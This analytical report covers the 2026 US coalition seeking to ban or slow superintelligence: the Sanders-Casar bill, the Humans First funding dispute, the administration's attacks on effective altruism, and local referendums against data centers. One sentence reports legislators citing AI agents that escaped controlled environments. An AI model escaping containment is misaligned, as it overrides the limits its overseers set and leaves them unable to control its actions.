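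The conditions for lifting the prohibition are also vague. Nobody has decided which scientists would count towards a consensus or how many could dissent. A government eager to proceed could appoint a panel of sympathetic scientists, and a determined minority of researchers could claim for decades that no consensus existed. "Strong public buy-in" is no easier to establish, because poll results depend so much on wording.

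The institute itself has interpreted polls loosely. In its October 2025 survey, 64 percent favoured holding off on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently counted everyone except the 5 percent who supported unregulated development, but someone who wants regulation may still want America to build it first. A future US president could interpret a poll just as loosely to claim that the public had consented.

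Prohibiting development is also difficult because a company may not know that a system outperforms people at nearly everything until after building and testing it. To prevent superintelligence, officials would have to restrict something they can measure earlier, such as the computing power used in training. Both the FRONTIER Act and Doug Fiefia's Utah bill use computing power to decide which companies have duties. Neither joint text specifies such a measure. A low limit would affect many systems that conservatives and businesses are happy to use.

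This vagueness has a reasonable defence. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped to draft the Declaration and sees it as a way for political opponents to press legislators together. She told Nguyen that to force a government to act, "you start with a statement of principles". If the coalition had argued about agencies and treaties in New Orleans, it might never have published anything. The cloning campaign settled on a precise and far-reaching ban, and it didn't get a law either. But the Declaration's partners have not yet told each other which partial measures they would accept, and a legislator who asks them will get different answers.

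### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

The Pro-Human Assembly of 15 September 2026 took the Declaration as its platform. The speakers announced by Axios included Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who had dropped the deal on state AI laws in 2025, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The programme also included Kim, Weingarten, Catholic Archbishop Salvatore Cordileone of San Francisco, and Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just left Anthropic. Two parents described conversations their children had with chatbots before killing themselves.

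Bernie Sanders and Bannon received most of the attention. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) says that they "shared a stage". According to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the “tech oligarchs”* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, Sanders's spokesperson had said that the two were not coordinating and did not want to appear together or share the stage. Il Foglio wrongly credits the two men with organising the event, so its paraphrase deserves some caution, but it fits the order of events, as Bannon came on after Sanders spoke.

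Bannon was the friendlier of the two. He said that Sanders had done "a great job of summarizing the risk" and that they were both trying to rise above partisanship, although they had very different opinions of Donald Trump. Sanders had just called the president's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing". Both men attacked the power of a few rich technology executives and warned of potentially catastrophic risks.

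Sanders called for legislation, but Bannon wanted Trump to use his executive powers because a law would be "enormously complicated and take a while", as Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) report in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*. On China, Sanders asked for a treaty and Bannon for a quarantine. Ben Cumming, the Future of Life Institute's head of communications, had said in April that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Beck, Sanders and Ralph Nader were "fighting for the same thing". They did share opponents and a general demand for human control, but they agreed much less on the remedy.

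Neither man was likely to succeed that month. Bannon wanted action from Trump, who had ruled it out the day before when he called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. The House was about to leave Washington until after the elections. Its Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, said Congress might "potentially" need guardrails, but on the day of the Assembly he rejected any moratorium on AI development because "we will lose the race".

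### From principles to a bill

Eight days later, on 23 September, Sanders and Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* dates the bill's introduction to 3 September, which may be when Sanders first announced the plan. At the Assembly he said he would introduce the bill the following week. The Assembly publicised the bill, but Sanders was evidently already working on it.

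The bill settles several questions that the joint texts leave open. The table draws on those texts and on the sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

| | Statement | Declaration | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the ban lasts | Until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in | The same | Permanently |
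| Other advanced AI | Not mentioned | Review before development where control is in doubt | A pause until federal rules are in place |
| Who enforces it | Nobody named | Independent overseers, no body named | A new cabinet department |
| Penalties | None | Criminal penalties for some executives | Up to 20 years in prison; forced closure of companies |
| Other countries | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | International agreements and export controls |

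These answers would make it hard for many signers to support the bill. A permanent ban should suit Moore, but it contradicts the condition that allowed Bengio to sign. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill, said only that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Bannon does not want American AI development to stop, so he would probably oppose the pause. His listeners might too, since fewer than half of Trump voters favoured a pause in Politico's September poll.

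The definition of superintelligence would also cause trouble. The Statement's note describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The sponsors' release refers to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk quotes a bill summary that also covers systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor might argue that some existing systems already meet that last test, and someone who signed the Statement to stop a hypothetical machine has not agreed to outlaw those.

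The Sanders-Casar bill had no Republican sponsor when it was introduced. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it as a proposal from leading progressives, and Congress had not passed it by early December. Legislators from both parties did support weaker measures. Earlier in September, a bipartisan group of ten House members had asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing AI agents that had escaped controlled environments (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The FRONTIER Act already had sponsors from both parties, but it would not prohibit superintelligence.

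After the Assembly, Trump took executive action on AI, but not the kind Bannon wanted. He announced plans for an "AI Force" and an official to lead federal AI policy, and he signed a voluntary accord with technology executives. At the United Nations on 22 September, he promised that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he also said in the speech that government documents would now use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. If the new usage catches on, campaigners for a ban on superintelligence will have to explain that they do not want to ban all AI.

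The institute has had more success with a Republican governor on a different subject. In March 2026, five days after announcing the Declaration, it reported that Ron DeSantis had directed Florida's agencies to work with it on AI companion apps (Future of Life Institute). The plan was to train crisis counsellors and create a form for residents to report harm. The partnership shows that a safety organisation can get a Republican administration to act on the harms that worry parents. There is no evidence that the Declaration led to it, and the two sides must have arranged it earlier.

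Sanders and Casar said their bill should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers, which they did in November. Like the FRONTIER Act, it expires in January, so the sponsors will have to introduce it again and persuade Democratic leaders to make time for it. They would need some Republican senators to pass it, and more to override the veto that Trump's UN speech makes likely. Bannon, Beck, Moore and Kim do not hold office, so the alliance still has to find those senators. The institute cannot campaign against senators who refuse, because its tax status bars it from taking sides in elections.

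## Humans First and the dispute over who pays

Unlike a joint statement, a permanent organisation needs money to pay staff. Humans First, the group behind the May 2026 letter from Trump's allies, began as a single movement for conservatives and progressives but abandoned that approach within weeks of its public launch. Its opponents have focused on its founders and the money they used.

### From two wings to one

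By May 2025 Joe Allen was summing up his views on AI as "Humans First". That year he met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the non-profit that had briefly employed John Sherman. Allen says they began discussing a new organisation that summer, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Zhang and another CAIS employee, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the organisation in California in January 2026.

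The group went public in March with Alex McCoy leading its left wing and Amy Kremer its right. McCoy, a former Marine and climate campaigner, had helped organise events for Kamala Harris. Kremer came out of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009, and co-founded Women for Trump. She also helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. CAIS staff had asked people including Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI to suggest someone to lead the conservatives. Steinhauser recommended Kremer because she was good at drawing crowds.

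Humans First held at least nine town halls that month. Spitfire News reported that the group campaigned in Florida for an AI bill backed by Ron DeSantis, and that Kremer led a group to the office of the state House speaker, who refused to hold a vote on it. At a church in Manhattan, organisers promoted a pledge for politicians to refuse money from eleven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. One organiser, Jeremy Ornstein, said that CAIS had incubated Humans First and given it a loan, which it would repay from later donations (NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*).

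Half an hour into the Manhattan meeting, David Sacks shared an article by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel and called Humans First "a censorship power play". The post received more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk shared it.

A month later Humans First announced that it would organise only conservatives, with Kremer as chair. The press release, quoted in Schachtel's publication The Dossier, said its progressive staff would "spin out into their own organization". Kremer said that left and right use different language and work in different ways, so the joint organisation "just wasn't going to work" (Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026)). Transformer thinks the attacks were also a major reason for the split, because Trump listened to critics such as Sacks and Marc Andreessen.

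Allen left because of the split. McCoy helped set up the progressive group, then left too. By August neither group had announced an executive director. Kremer had meanwhile hired people with strong Trump credentials, including an adviser from Trump's first White House and a woman who had signed alternate ballots certifying that he won Georgia in 2020.

On 18 July, Humans First held a national day of protest against data centers. Transformer's reporter went to the protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where more than thirty people turned up in wildfire smoke and heavy rain. They included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties, and most knew little about Humans First beyond its name. The local organiser first learned of Kremer's role in the January 6 rally from a journalist on the day of the protest.

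### The astroturfing charge

In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Schachtel alleges astroturfing, the practice of presenting a campaign organised and funded from above as if ordinary citizens had started it. He argues that effective altruists could not win conservative support for AI regulation under their own name because their donors are progressives from the San Francisco Bay Area, so they built a group that looked populist and recruited Allen to make it credible. He believes the real aim is to control what AI systems may say. After the split, he argued that the same donors now had two front groups.

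After the July protests, the Innovation Council, which promotes Trump's AI plans, made the same accusation. Townhall (2026) reported that its founder, Tylor Budowich, called Humans First a "front-group that is trying to divide conservatives". Townhall drew on a Fox News Digital review, which found CAIS staff named in the incorporation records, a chapter of the Illinois Green Party among the protest organisers, and sparse crowds at several protests.

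Almost everyone who has written about this has a stake in it. Transformer describes Schachtel as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group that supports the administration on AI. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which distributes the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Schachtel complains about this foundation more than any other donor.

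| Part of the charge | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS created the group | CAIS staff incorporated it and looked for its conservative leader; CAIS lent it money | Very little |
| Moskovitz pays for it | His foundation gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024 | That some of this money reached Humans First |
| The founders hid their role | Schachtel says the website did not name them | That they meant to deceive; organisers named CAIS when reporters asked |
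| Donors decide its message | Nothing public | That CAIS or its donors dictate its positions |
| It has no grassroots support | Small crowds at several July protests | That the people who came were not sincere |

Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not given to CAIS for several years, that Humans First had separated from CAIS before she joined, and that "we have not taken any money from him". She may well be right about when Moskovitz last gave, but CAIS could have lent out money it had received earlier. Her claim about the separation is hard to reconcile with Steinhauser's account, in which CAIS staff were looking for someone like her at the start of the year, just as the group was being set up. She also told Transformer that Humans First had not yet repaid the loan, but would not say how large it was.

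Schachtel thinks the split proves his case, because members of a real movement would revolt if it turned conservative over a weekend. He saw no backlash, though Allen left over the change. Still, a few people evidently could make that decision for everyone else, which supports the claim that Humans First was run from above.

The evidence that donors wrote the message is much weaker. Allen had been attacking AI on Steve Bannon's programme for years before the group existed, and he told NBC News that any attempt to "tell me what to say, will fail". Moskovitz has also invested in Anthropic, so a front group for him would be unlikely to ask politicians to refuse the company's money.

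The Green Party's involvement proves less than Townhall suggests. Humans First invited local groups to sign up for the day of protest, so anyone who disliked data centers could take part. The party's presence is awkward for an organisation that calls itself conservative, but it does not mean that the party runs Humans First.

### What disclosure could have answered

The founders could have published a short statement on launch day that named the two CAIS employees, gave the size and terms of the loan, listed any other large donors and explained who appointed the board. Nobody could then have claimed to uncover the group's origins by reading its incorporation papers.

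The terms of the loan matter more than its size, because a lender who can demand repayment at any time, or forgive the debt, has some power over a borrower that is short of money. If the contract gave CAIS no say over the group's positions, publishing it would answer the charge of donor control better than Kremer's assurance that she is "not for sale". If it did give CAIS a say, conservatives had good reason to want to know that before they joined.

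Disclosure would not have satisfied everyone. Ornstein told NBC News about the loan in March, but in July Townhall still presented it as part of a hidden paper trail. Some conservatives would also have stayed away from a group that announced its ties to CAIS, but they were likely to learn about those ties anyway, and they ended up hearing about them from Sacks.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was more open about a later project. In October 2026 it announced that it was supporting Team Human, a campaign in which online creators ask their followers to back a global slowdown in AI development. Opponents can still object to CAIS's involvement, but the announcement makes it harder to portray that involvement as secret.

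### Separate arms for each party

Other safety groups also approach Republicans and Democrats separately. Public First Action, a non-profit that supports AI rules, funds a Republican super PAC called Defending Our Values, a Democratic one called Jobs and Democracy, and a nonpartisan one. The two partisan PACs can each address their own side's voters without appearing together, which is roughly what Kremer wanted from the split. The difference is that these PACs still share a funder.

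Its donors are hard to identify because a non-profit of this kind, unlike a super PAC, need not name them. When it gives to a super PAC, the public record shows only the non-profit's name. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that at least $5.5 million had reached the three PACs this way from people whose names remain secret. Anthropic had given Public First Action $20 million on condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who was named because he gave $500,000 directly to one of the PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

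Hiding donors is standard, and groups on the other side do it too. Innovation Council Action hides its donors while its adviser accuses Humans First of concealment. But Public First Action wants AI companies to be more transparent, so secrecy is more damaging to it. The amounts involved also make the secrecy harder to excuse as that of a small underdog. By mid-October 2026, safety PACs had become a major source of campaign money, while Leading the Future, the industry's best-known super PAC, had reported no new donations for a quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

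The Alliance for Secure AI relies on a different kind of credibility. Its leader, Steinhauser, is a former Tea Party organiser, so he can approach Republicans as one of them. His background helps with trust, but it does not show who funds the group. Kremer's background is also firmly conservative, and it did not protect Humans First from the dispute over its funding.

### The campaign against effective altruism

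Sacks blamed donors for the public's distrust of AI long before Humans First existed. In November 2025 he cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried (Fortune (2025)). The Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's "America First" politics, later counted $5.9 billion over six years, but that total includes left-of-center causes and other grants, so it is not an estimate of what the movement spent on AI.

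In September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, the White House and the Pentagon took up the theme. In his posts calling AI safety fears a hoax, Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them (Stan (2026), *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears*). In another post, he said the doomsayers were working for people who "do not have the best interests of the United States in mind" and promised that the public would soon find out who those people were (Mother Jones, *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026)).

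By 15 September, the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, had told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The slogan appeared over a picture of Trump saluting. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he at first took the post for satire.

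A memo that circulated in the White House the following week shows how the campaign used money and family ties. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that an outside political adviser to Trump wrote it. The memo counts Amodei among the builders of the effective altruist network. It also notes that his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to a man who once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety, and it calls these connections "the Anthropic knot". It then lists causes that most conservatives would find strange or offensive, such as shrimp welfare and rights for digital minds, without showing that Amodei holds these views. A reader can come to distrust his warning without considering whether AI is dangerous.

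The memo is effective because some of the connections are real. Effective altruist donors did fund much of the AI safety field, and 70 percent of the movement's members lean left, according to a 2024 survey cited in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). But some funding ties are awkward for the administration too. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Scribner notes, and OpenAI's president helped fund Leading the Future. Donor ties also can't explain why Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September after helping to spread the attack on Humans First in March.

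The campaign made working with safety groups riskier for conservatives. In March, a link to CAIS meant trouble with Sacks and his followers. By late September, it could mean a link to a movement that the Trump administration had declared un-American. A Republican legislator might now want to know who funds a group before meeting with it, even if he agrees with everything it asks for.

It is unclear whether the campaign changed public opinion. Forlini cites Politico's mid-September poll to suggest that it may have backfired, but the campaign had barely begun when Politico finished its interviews.

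The people under attack have responded in different ways. Amodei says he is not an effective altruist. CAIS wrote in March that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better", even though it had taken more than $10 million from the movement's largest foundation. The movement's own organisations have chosen to explain themselves. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, admitted that its ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread them, and said he saw the attention as an opportunity (AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026)). His approach seems better suited to an alliance that depends on trust, because a denial invites opponents to look for more funding ties to the movement.

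### The cost on the left

Working with Bannon and Kremer alienates some progressives too, though there is less evidence of the consequences. Before the Kenilworth protest, some progressives wrote to the local organiser because they feared that Humans First also stood for white nationalism and attacks on women's rights. She went ahead with the protest, and Transformer does not report whether those who wrote to her attended.

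Spitfire News, whose reporter attended the Manhattan meeting, raised a more practical objection. Progressives may help pass a law, but Trump's administration or governors like DeSantis will enforce it. Almost everyone in the church hall said they worried about mass surveillance, yet the Florida bill that Humans First supported would probably require adults to prove their age online. Progressives who accept this objection could share all of the alliance's worries about AI companies and still refuse to help write its laws.

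The industry can also use Kremer's record against her. She was one of the first to promote the theory that Barack Obama was born abroad, and she campaigned to overturn the 2020 election. Nathan Leamer, who helps run Leading the Future's advocacy arm, said in May that "no one is better at storming buildings". Remarks like that could discourage progressives and moderate Republicans.

Reports about Humans First and the joint declarations describe unease of this kind, but they do not name a union, scientist or funder who withdrew because of Bannon. In September 2026, the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA and the Progressive Democrats of America still appeared alongside him on the list of supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. That is some evidence against a mass withdrawal, but the list would not show whether a scientist had quietly declined a later invitation.

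The left's clearest loss came from pressure on the right. When Humans First split, the conservatives kept its name and public profile, and the progressives had to start again. A few months later, the progressives had lost McCoy, their best-known organiser, while Kremer was meeting lawmakers and planning a bus tour.

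## Local opposition to data centers in conservative communities

Humans First's day of protest in July 2026 joined an existing movement against data centers, the warehouses full of computers that train and run AI systems. Mother Jones' *Turns out, nobody wants a data center in their backyard* (2026) reported in May that a tracking website had counted at least 268 local opposition groups in 37 states. Many of these fights are in Republican areas. CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026) cites research finding that 75 percent of data centers under construction, and 80 percent of those in planning, are in predominantly Republican states. The alliance would gain a great deal if people who oppose data centers also wanted rules for the AI that runs in them.

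### What residents object to

A large data center can use as much electricity as a small city. If the utility builds new power lines and plants to supply it and spreads the cost over all its customers, households pay for a facility that will employ few of them. Operators also use water to cool the computers. In drought-stricken New Mexico, ranchers and farmers fear for their water rights as Oracle and OpenAI build a $165 billion complex, according to the Associated Press' *How Data Center Controversies Have Transformed the Midterm Elections* (2026). Other residents complain about noise, fumes from on-site gas turbines and the loss of farmland.

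The way officials make these deals also angers people. KIOS's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) describes how the head of Louisiana's economic development agency first heard of a huge Meta project when a power company's chief executive took her aside in a hotel lobby, fifteen minutes after her appointment. States then often add tax breaks, which in Texas cost more than a billion dollars a year.

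Conservatives and liberals describe the problem in similar terms. Halper, Clement and colleagues, in *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers, voters have turned against*, interviewed a "bleeding-heart" liberal and a Christian conservative in Virginia, and both blamed companies that profit at residents' expense. Some developers dispute that the anger is local. Kevin O'Leary, a television investor who wants to build in Utah, called the people at one meeting "professional protesters" and later said his opponents were proxies for the Chinese government. Humans First faced a similar charge, though its critics could cite incorporation papers as evidence.

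### A zoning fight in Wilmington, Ohio

In February 2026 the city of Wilmington rezoned four parcels totaling more than 500 acres from rural residential to light industrial. The land was next to a proposed data center campus. Wilmington is the seat of Clinton County, which votes heavily Republican, so Trump's enthusiasm for data centers might have been expected to influence opinion there.

Opponents forced a referendum on each of the four changes. On 3 November voters reversed all of them, each with at least 79 percent of the vote, according to the unofficial results in WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). The land returned to its old zoning, so industrial use would require the city to rezone it again.

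But the referendums covered only the land beside the campus, and WVXU expects Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead largely as planned. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains that state law often protects approvals a developer already holds. Wilmington's opponents may therefore have limited the project's growth without stopping it.

Two other cities in heavily Republican Ohio counties punished their officials. Urbana banned data centers that draw more than 7.5 megawatts and recalled its mayor with 73 percent of the vote. Piqua set its limit at 25 megawatts and removed three commissioners, each by at least 70 percent of the vote. WVXU's reporter attributed Ohioans' votes to concerns about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secrecy, and did not mention any danger from AI itself.

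### How many Republicans are opposed

In August 2026, survey researchers writing in The Conversation asked 1,000 adults about data centers in their communities. Sixty-five percent were opposed, including 52 percent of Republicans. The sample had perhaps 300 Republicans, so 52 percent is too close to half to establish that most Republicans are opposed. Other polls differ on whether most are. The figures below include a New York Times/Siena poll reported by Helhoski in *Data Centers Are a Potent, Bipartisan Battleground in the Midterms* and a Politico poll from the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. The summer survey comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*.

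| Poll, 2026 | Question | Republicans opposed | Democrats opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | New data centers in your area | 54% | 69% |
| Politico, July (Washington Examiner) | Within three miles of your home | 33% (Trump voters) | 53% (Harris voters) |
| The Conversation, August | Construction in your community | 52% | 76% |
| New York Times/Siena, September (Helhoski) | Data center construction | 47% | 75% |

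The pollsters asked different questions, so the table can't be used to measure change over time. Republicans are near an even split in three of the four polls, and Democrats are more opposed than Republicans in all four. The gap widened quickly in Wisconsin, according to Marquette Law School polls quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the share of Democrats who said the costs of large data centers outweigh the benefits rose from 56 to 85 percent, while the share of Republicans rose from 53 to 55 percent.

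Trump has failed to persuade many of his own voters to accept data centers. He has said that communities without them will end up "backwards and poor", yet about half of Republicans still don't want one nearby. He may have more influence on voters' views of catastrophic risk, because they can't check his claim that an AI takeover is a hoax the way they can check his claims about data centers against their own electricity bills.

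### Whether the anger is about AI

Respondents to the August survey explained their opposition in their own words. Twenty-eight percent cited environmental harm, 15 percent quality of life, and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, though one of them wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", a demand similar to those of AI safety advocates.

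These answers may understate the role of AI, because someone who dislikes AI companies may still mention water first. Experiments can avoid this problem. The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a randomised comparison of data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. The researchers concluded that people judged the other facilities on their pros and cons, but judged data centers by their opinion of the whole AI industry. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) summarises the underlying attitude as distrust of developers, Big Tech and the federal government.

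An Echelon Insights poll also found that 49 percent of Republicans supported a data center with no stated purpose, but only 24 percent supported one for AI. Among Democrats, support fell from 23 to 13 percent. Davis reports these results in the column *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers*, which a data center company helps fund.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Annenberg, which asked the same questions in February and March and again in June and July. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49 to 61 percent, while the shares of Americans who expected AI to harm the country and who thought the government had done too little to regulate it stayed about the same. People who used AI heavily were less pessimistic than other people about its effect on the country, but just as opposed to a data center nearby.

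These results are compatible, because dislike of AI companies can make people more hostile to a data center even though a fight over one does little to change what they think about AI. Safety advocates need these fights to change opinions about AI, but Annenberg's surveys found no such effect during four months of intense local organising. The surveys ended before September's front-page news about AI agents and extinction, so a later one might find an effect.

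Even the Virginia findings offer safety advocates less support than the headline of WVTF's *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (2026) suggests. Maura Austin, who wrote the report, told WVTF that many people wonder whether AI will take their jobs and disrupt the economy, concerns that are closer to Steve Bannon's than to MIRI's.

### The November ballot measures

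On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose the more restrictive option in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people with a project already under way, where voters rejected an extra layer of review. Counts vary slightly because trackers disagree about which measures qualify. According to Trish's *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*, the restrictions won by an average of 49 points and passed in both deeply Republican Edgewater, Florida, and solidly Democratic Alhambra, California.

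Opponents had largely chosen where the votes took place. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and people rarely collect signatures in towns without strong opposition. A 98 percent success rate in such places is weak evidence about the rest of the country, and Trish notes that developers have proposed more than 600 data centers.

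Many of the measures were also more limited than outright bans. Many apply only to data centers above 25 megawatts or last only 180 days. One of the most popular in Ohio, which passed with 87 percent of the vote in the village of Perry, will require developers who want tax incentives to post a bond backing their promises about jobs and revenue, but it doesn't ban data centers.

### Whether data centers cost Republicans their majorities

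*Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Democratic-aligned groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers. Sherrod Brown called Ohio's Republican senator, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him. The Senate Republicans' own campaign arm had called the issue "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" in an August memo, quoted in *The GOP'S Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026).

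Newsweek reported that the politicians friendliest to AI were the most likely to lose. It scored every member of Congress from sceptic to booster and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. This is weak evidence unless we know what share of all House Republicans in close races were boosters. If that share was also about 13 in 15, we would expect the same result even if no voter cared about AI. Newsweek would have to show that boosters lost more often than sceptical Republicans in similar seats, but it gives only party averages on data centers, 3.64 out of 5 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. Those averages suggest that boosters were already common among Republicans.

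The Senate figure also has an arithmetic problem. Newsweek says that "two of the five" defeated Republican incumbents, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40 percent. Newsweek reaches 60 percent only by adding a third senator, from South Carolina, because she received a lot of money from the industry's side, and with only five cases, each senator changes the result by 20 points.

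Humans First compared 1,540 counties in 16 states and reported that those with large data centers shifted an extra 2.2 points towards Democrats. The Daily Yonder counted about 30 of 529 operating data centers in rural counties, so counties that have one are mostly metropolitan. These counties may have moved towards Democrats for other reasons, such as petrol prices or a more educated population, so a fair test has to compare them with counties that have similar density, education, income and previous voting patterns. Counting only existing data centers also leaves out places like Wilmington, where people were fighting a proposed one.

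Even a perfectly controlled study of this kind cannot show which voters changed their behavior. The 2.2 points could come from Republicans who switched, Republicans who stayed home, or Democrats who turned out in larger numbers. Only the first two would suggest that data centers had weakened voters' loyalty to the party. Humans First, which tells Republicans they will lose elections if they ignore AI, also has a stake in the finding.

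Surveys of individuals come closer to showing whether opposition to data centers changed votes. In the August survey, opponents of data centers preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48 percent to 25, and the link held after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographic traits. But people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have then adopted the party's complaint about data centers. In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said the issue weighed heavily. About two thirds of them were Democrats, most of whom would have voted for their party anyway. High fuel costs and weariness with Trump were also hurting Republicans, as the conservative site Hot Air argued afterwards.

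Several Republicans tried to avoid a backlash from voters by turning against new data centers. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, paused them in August after promoting his state as a hub for AI, and Mike Rogers, running for the Senate in Michigan, called for a one-year moratorium on building them. Both lost their elections. Voters may not have believed them, or may have cared more about other issues.

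### Hawley's moratorium

A week after the election, Josh Hawley became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium on data centers. He included it in a list of things Republicans should do before losing their majority, along with defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax. He had reason to in his own state, Missouri, where voters in Festus had unseated four council members in April over a $6 billion data center project.

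Josh Hawley's spokesperson told the Washington Examiner, in a report reposted on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page, that the moratorium would last until Congress guaranteed that rates would not go up. Such a guarantee might look like the bill Hawley introduced in February with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, which would make data centers bring their own power supply, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

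A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop construction of AI data centers, including any above 20 megawatts, until Congress creates a system of government review for AI products before deployment. The bill also sets conditions on jobs, electricity prices and local consent, as Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) explains.

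A safety advocate could support either proposal but would gain much more from the second. Under Hawley's terms, a company that built its own power plant could go back to training any model it liked. Under the other bill, construction could not resume until Congress had passed something like the testing law that Bannon's allies asked Trump for in May. Hawley has backed safety legislation before and may well want it here too, but his terms do not require it.

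### What could carry over to catastrophic risk

AI safety advocates have more reason to seek an alliance with local opponents than the 13 percent figure suggests. These opponents already distrust the companies and have seen officials take a developer's promises on trust, so they would recognize the problem with companies testing their own models for dangerous behaviour. They also have membership lists, lawyers and experience of winning. In Ohio, a statewide coalition helped more than a dozen communities draft their measures and is now collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment. AI safety groups have nothing comparable in rural Ohio.

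Residents' complaints call for different remedies. A company can satisfy those who want lower bills by paying for its own electricity, and those who want quiet by building somewhere else. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two replies to an argument for building more data centers, and making companies protect consumers and pay their share did 40 points better than slowing or stopping construction. But Austin's research suggests that money alone will not end the opposition, since even direct payments to residents, the most effective offer she tested, left support below average.

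Local victories may not slow AI development much either. Companies can move to states with fewer restrictions, as The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* notes. A National Law Review article predicts that the limits will make existing data centers more valuable, because they will face less new competition. In Bruce Yandle's terms, opponents in Wilmington would then be the "Baptists," who support the limits on principle, and some Silicon Valley companies would be the "bootleggers," who profit from them. A national moratorium would be harder to avoid inside the United States, and advocates who want a slowdown might welcome it whatever its supporters' reasons.

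Distrust of the federal government is another difficulty. It helps advocates fight preemption but makes it harder to build support for a law like the FRONTIER Act, which depends on trust in the Commerce Department.

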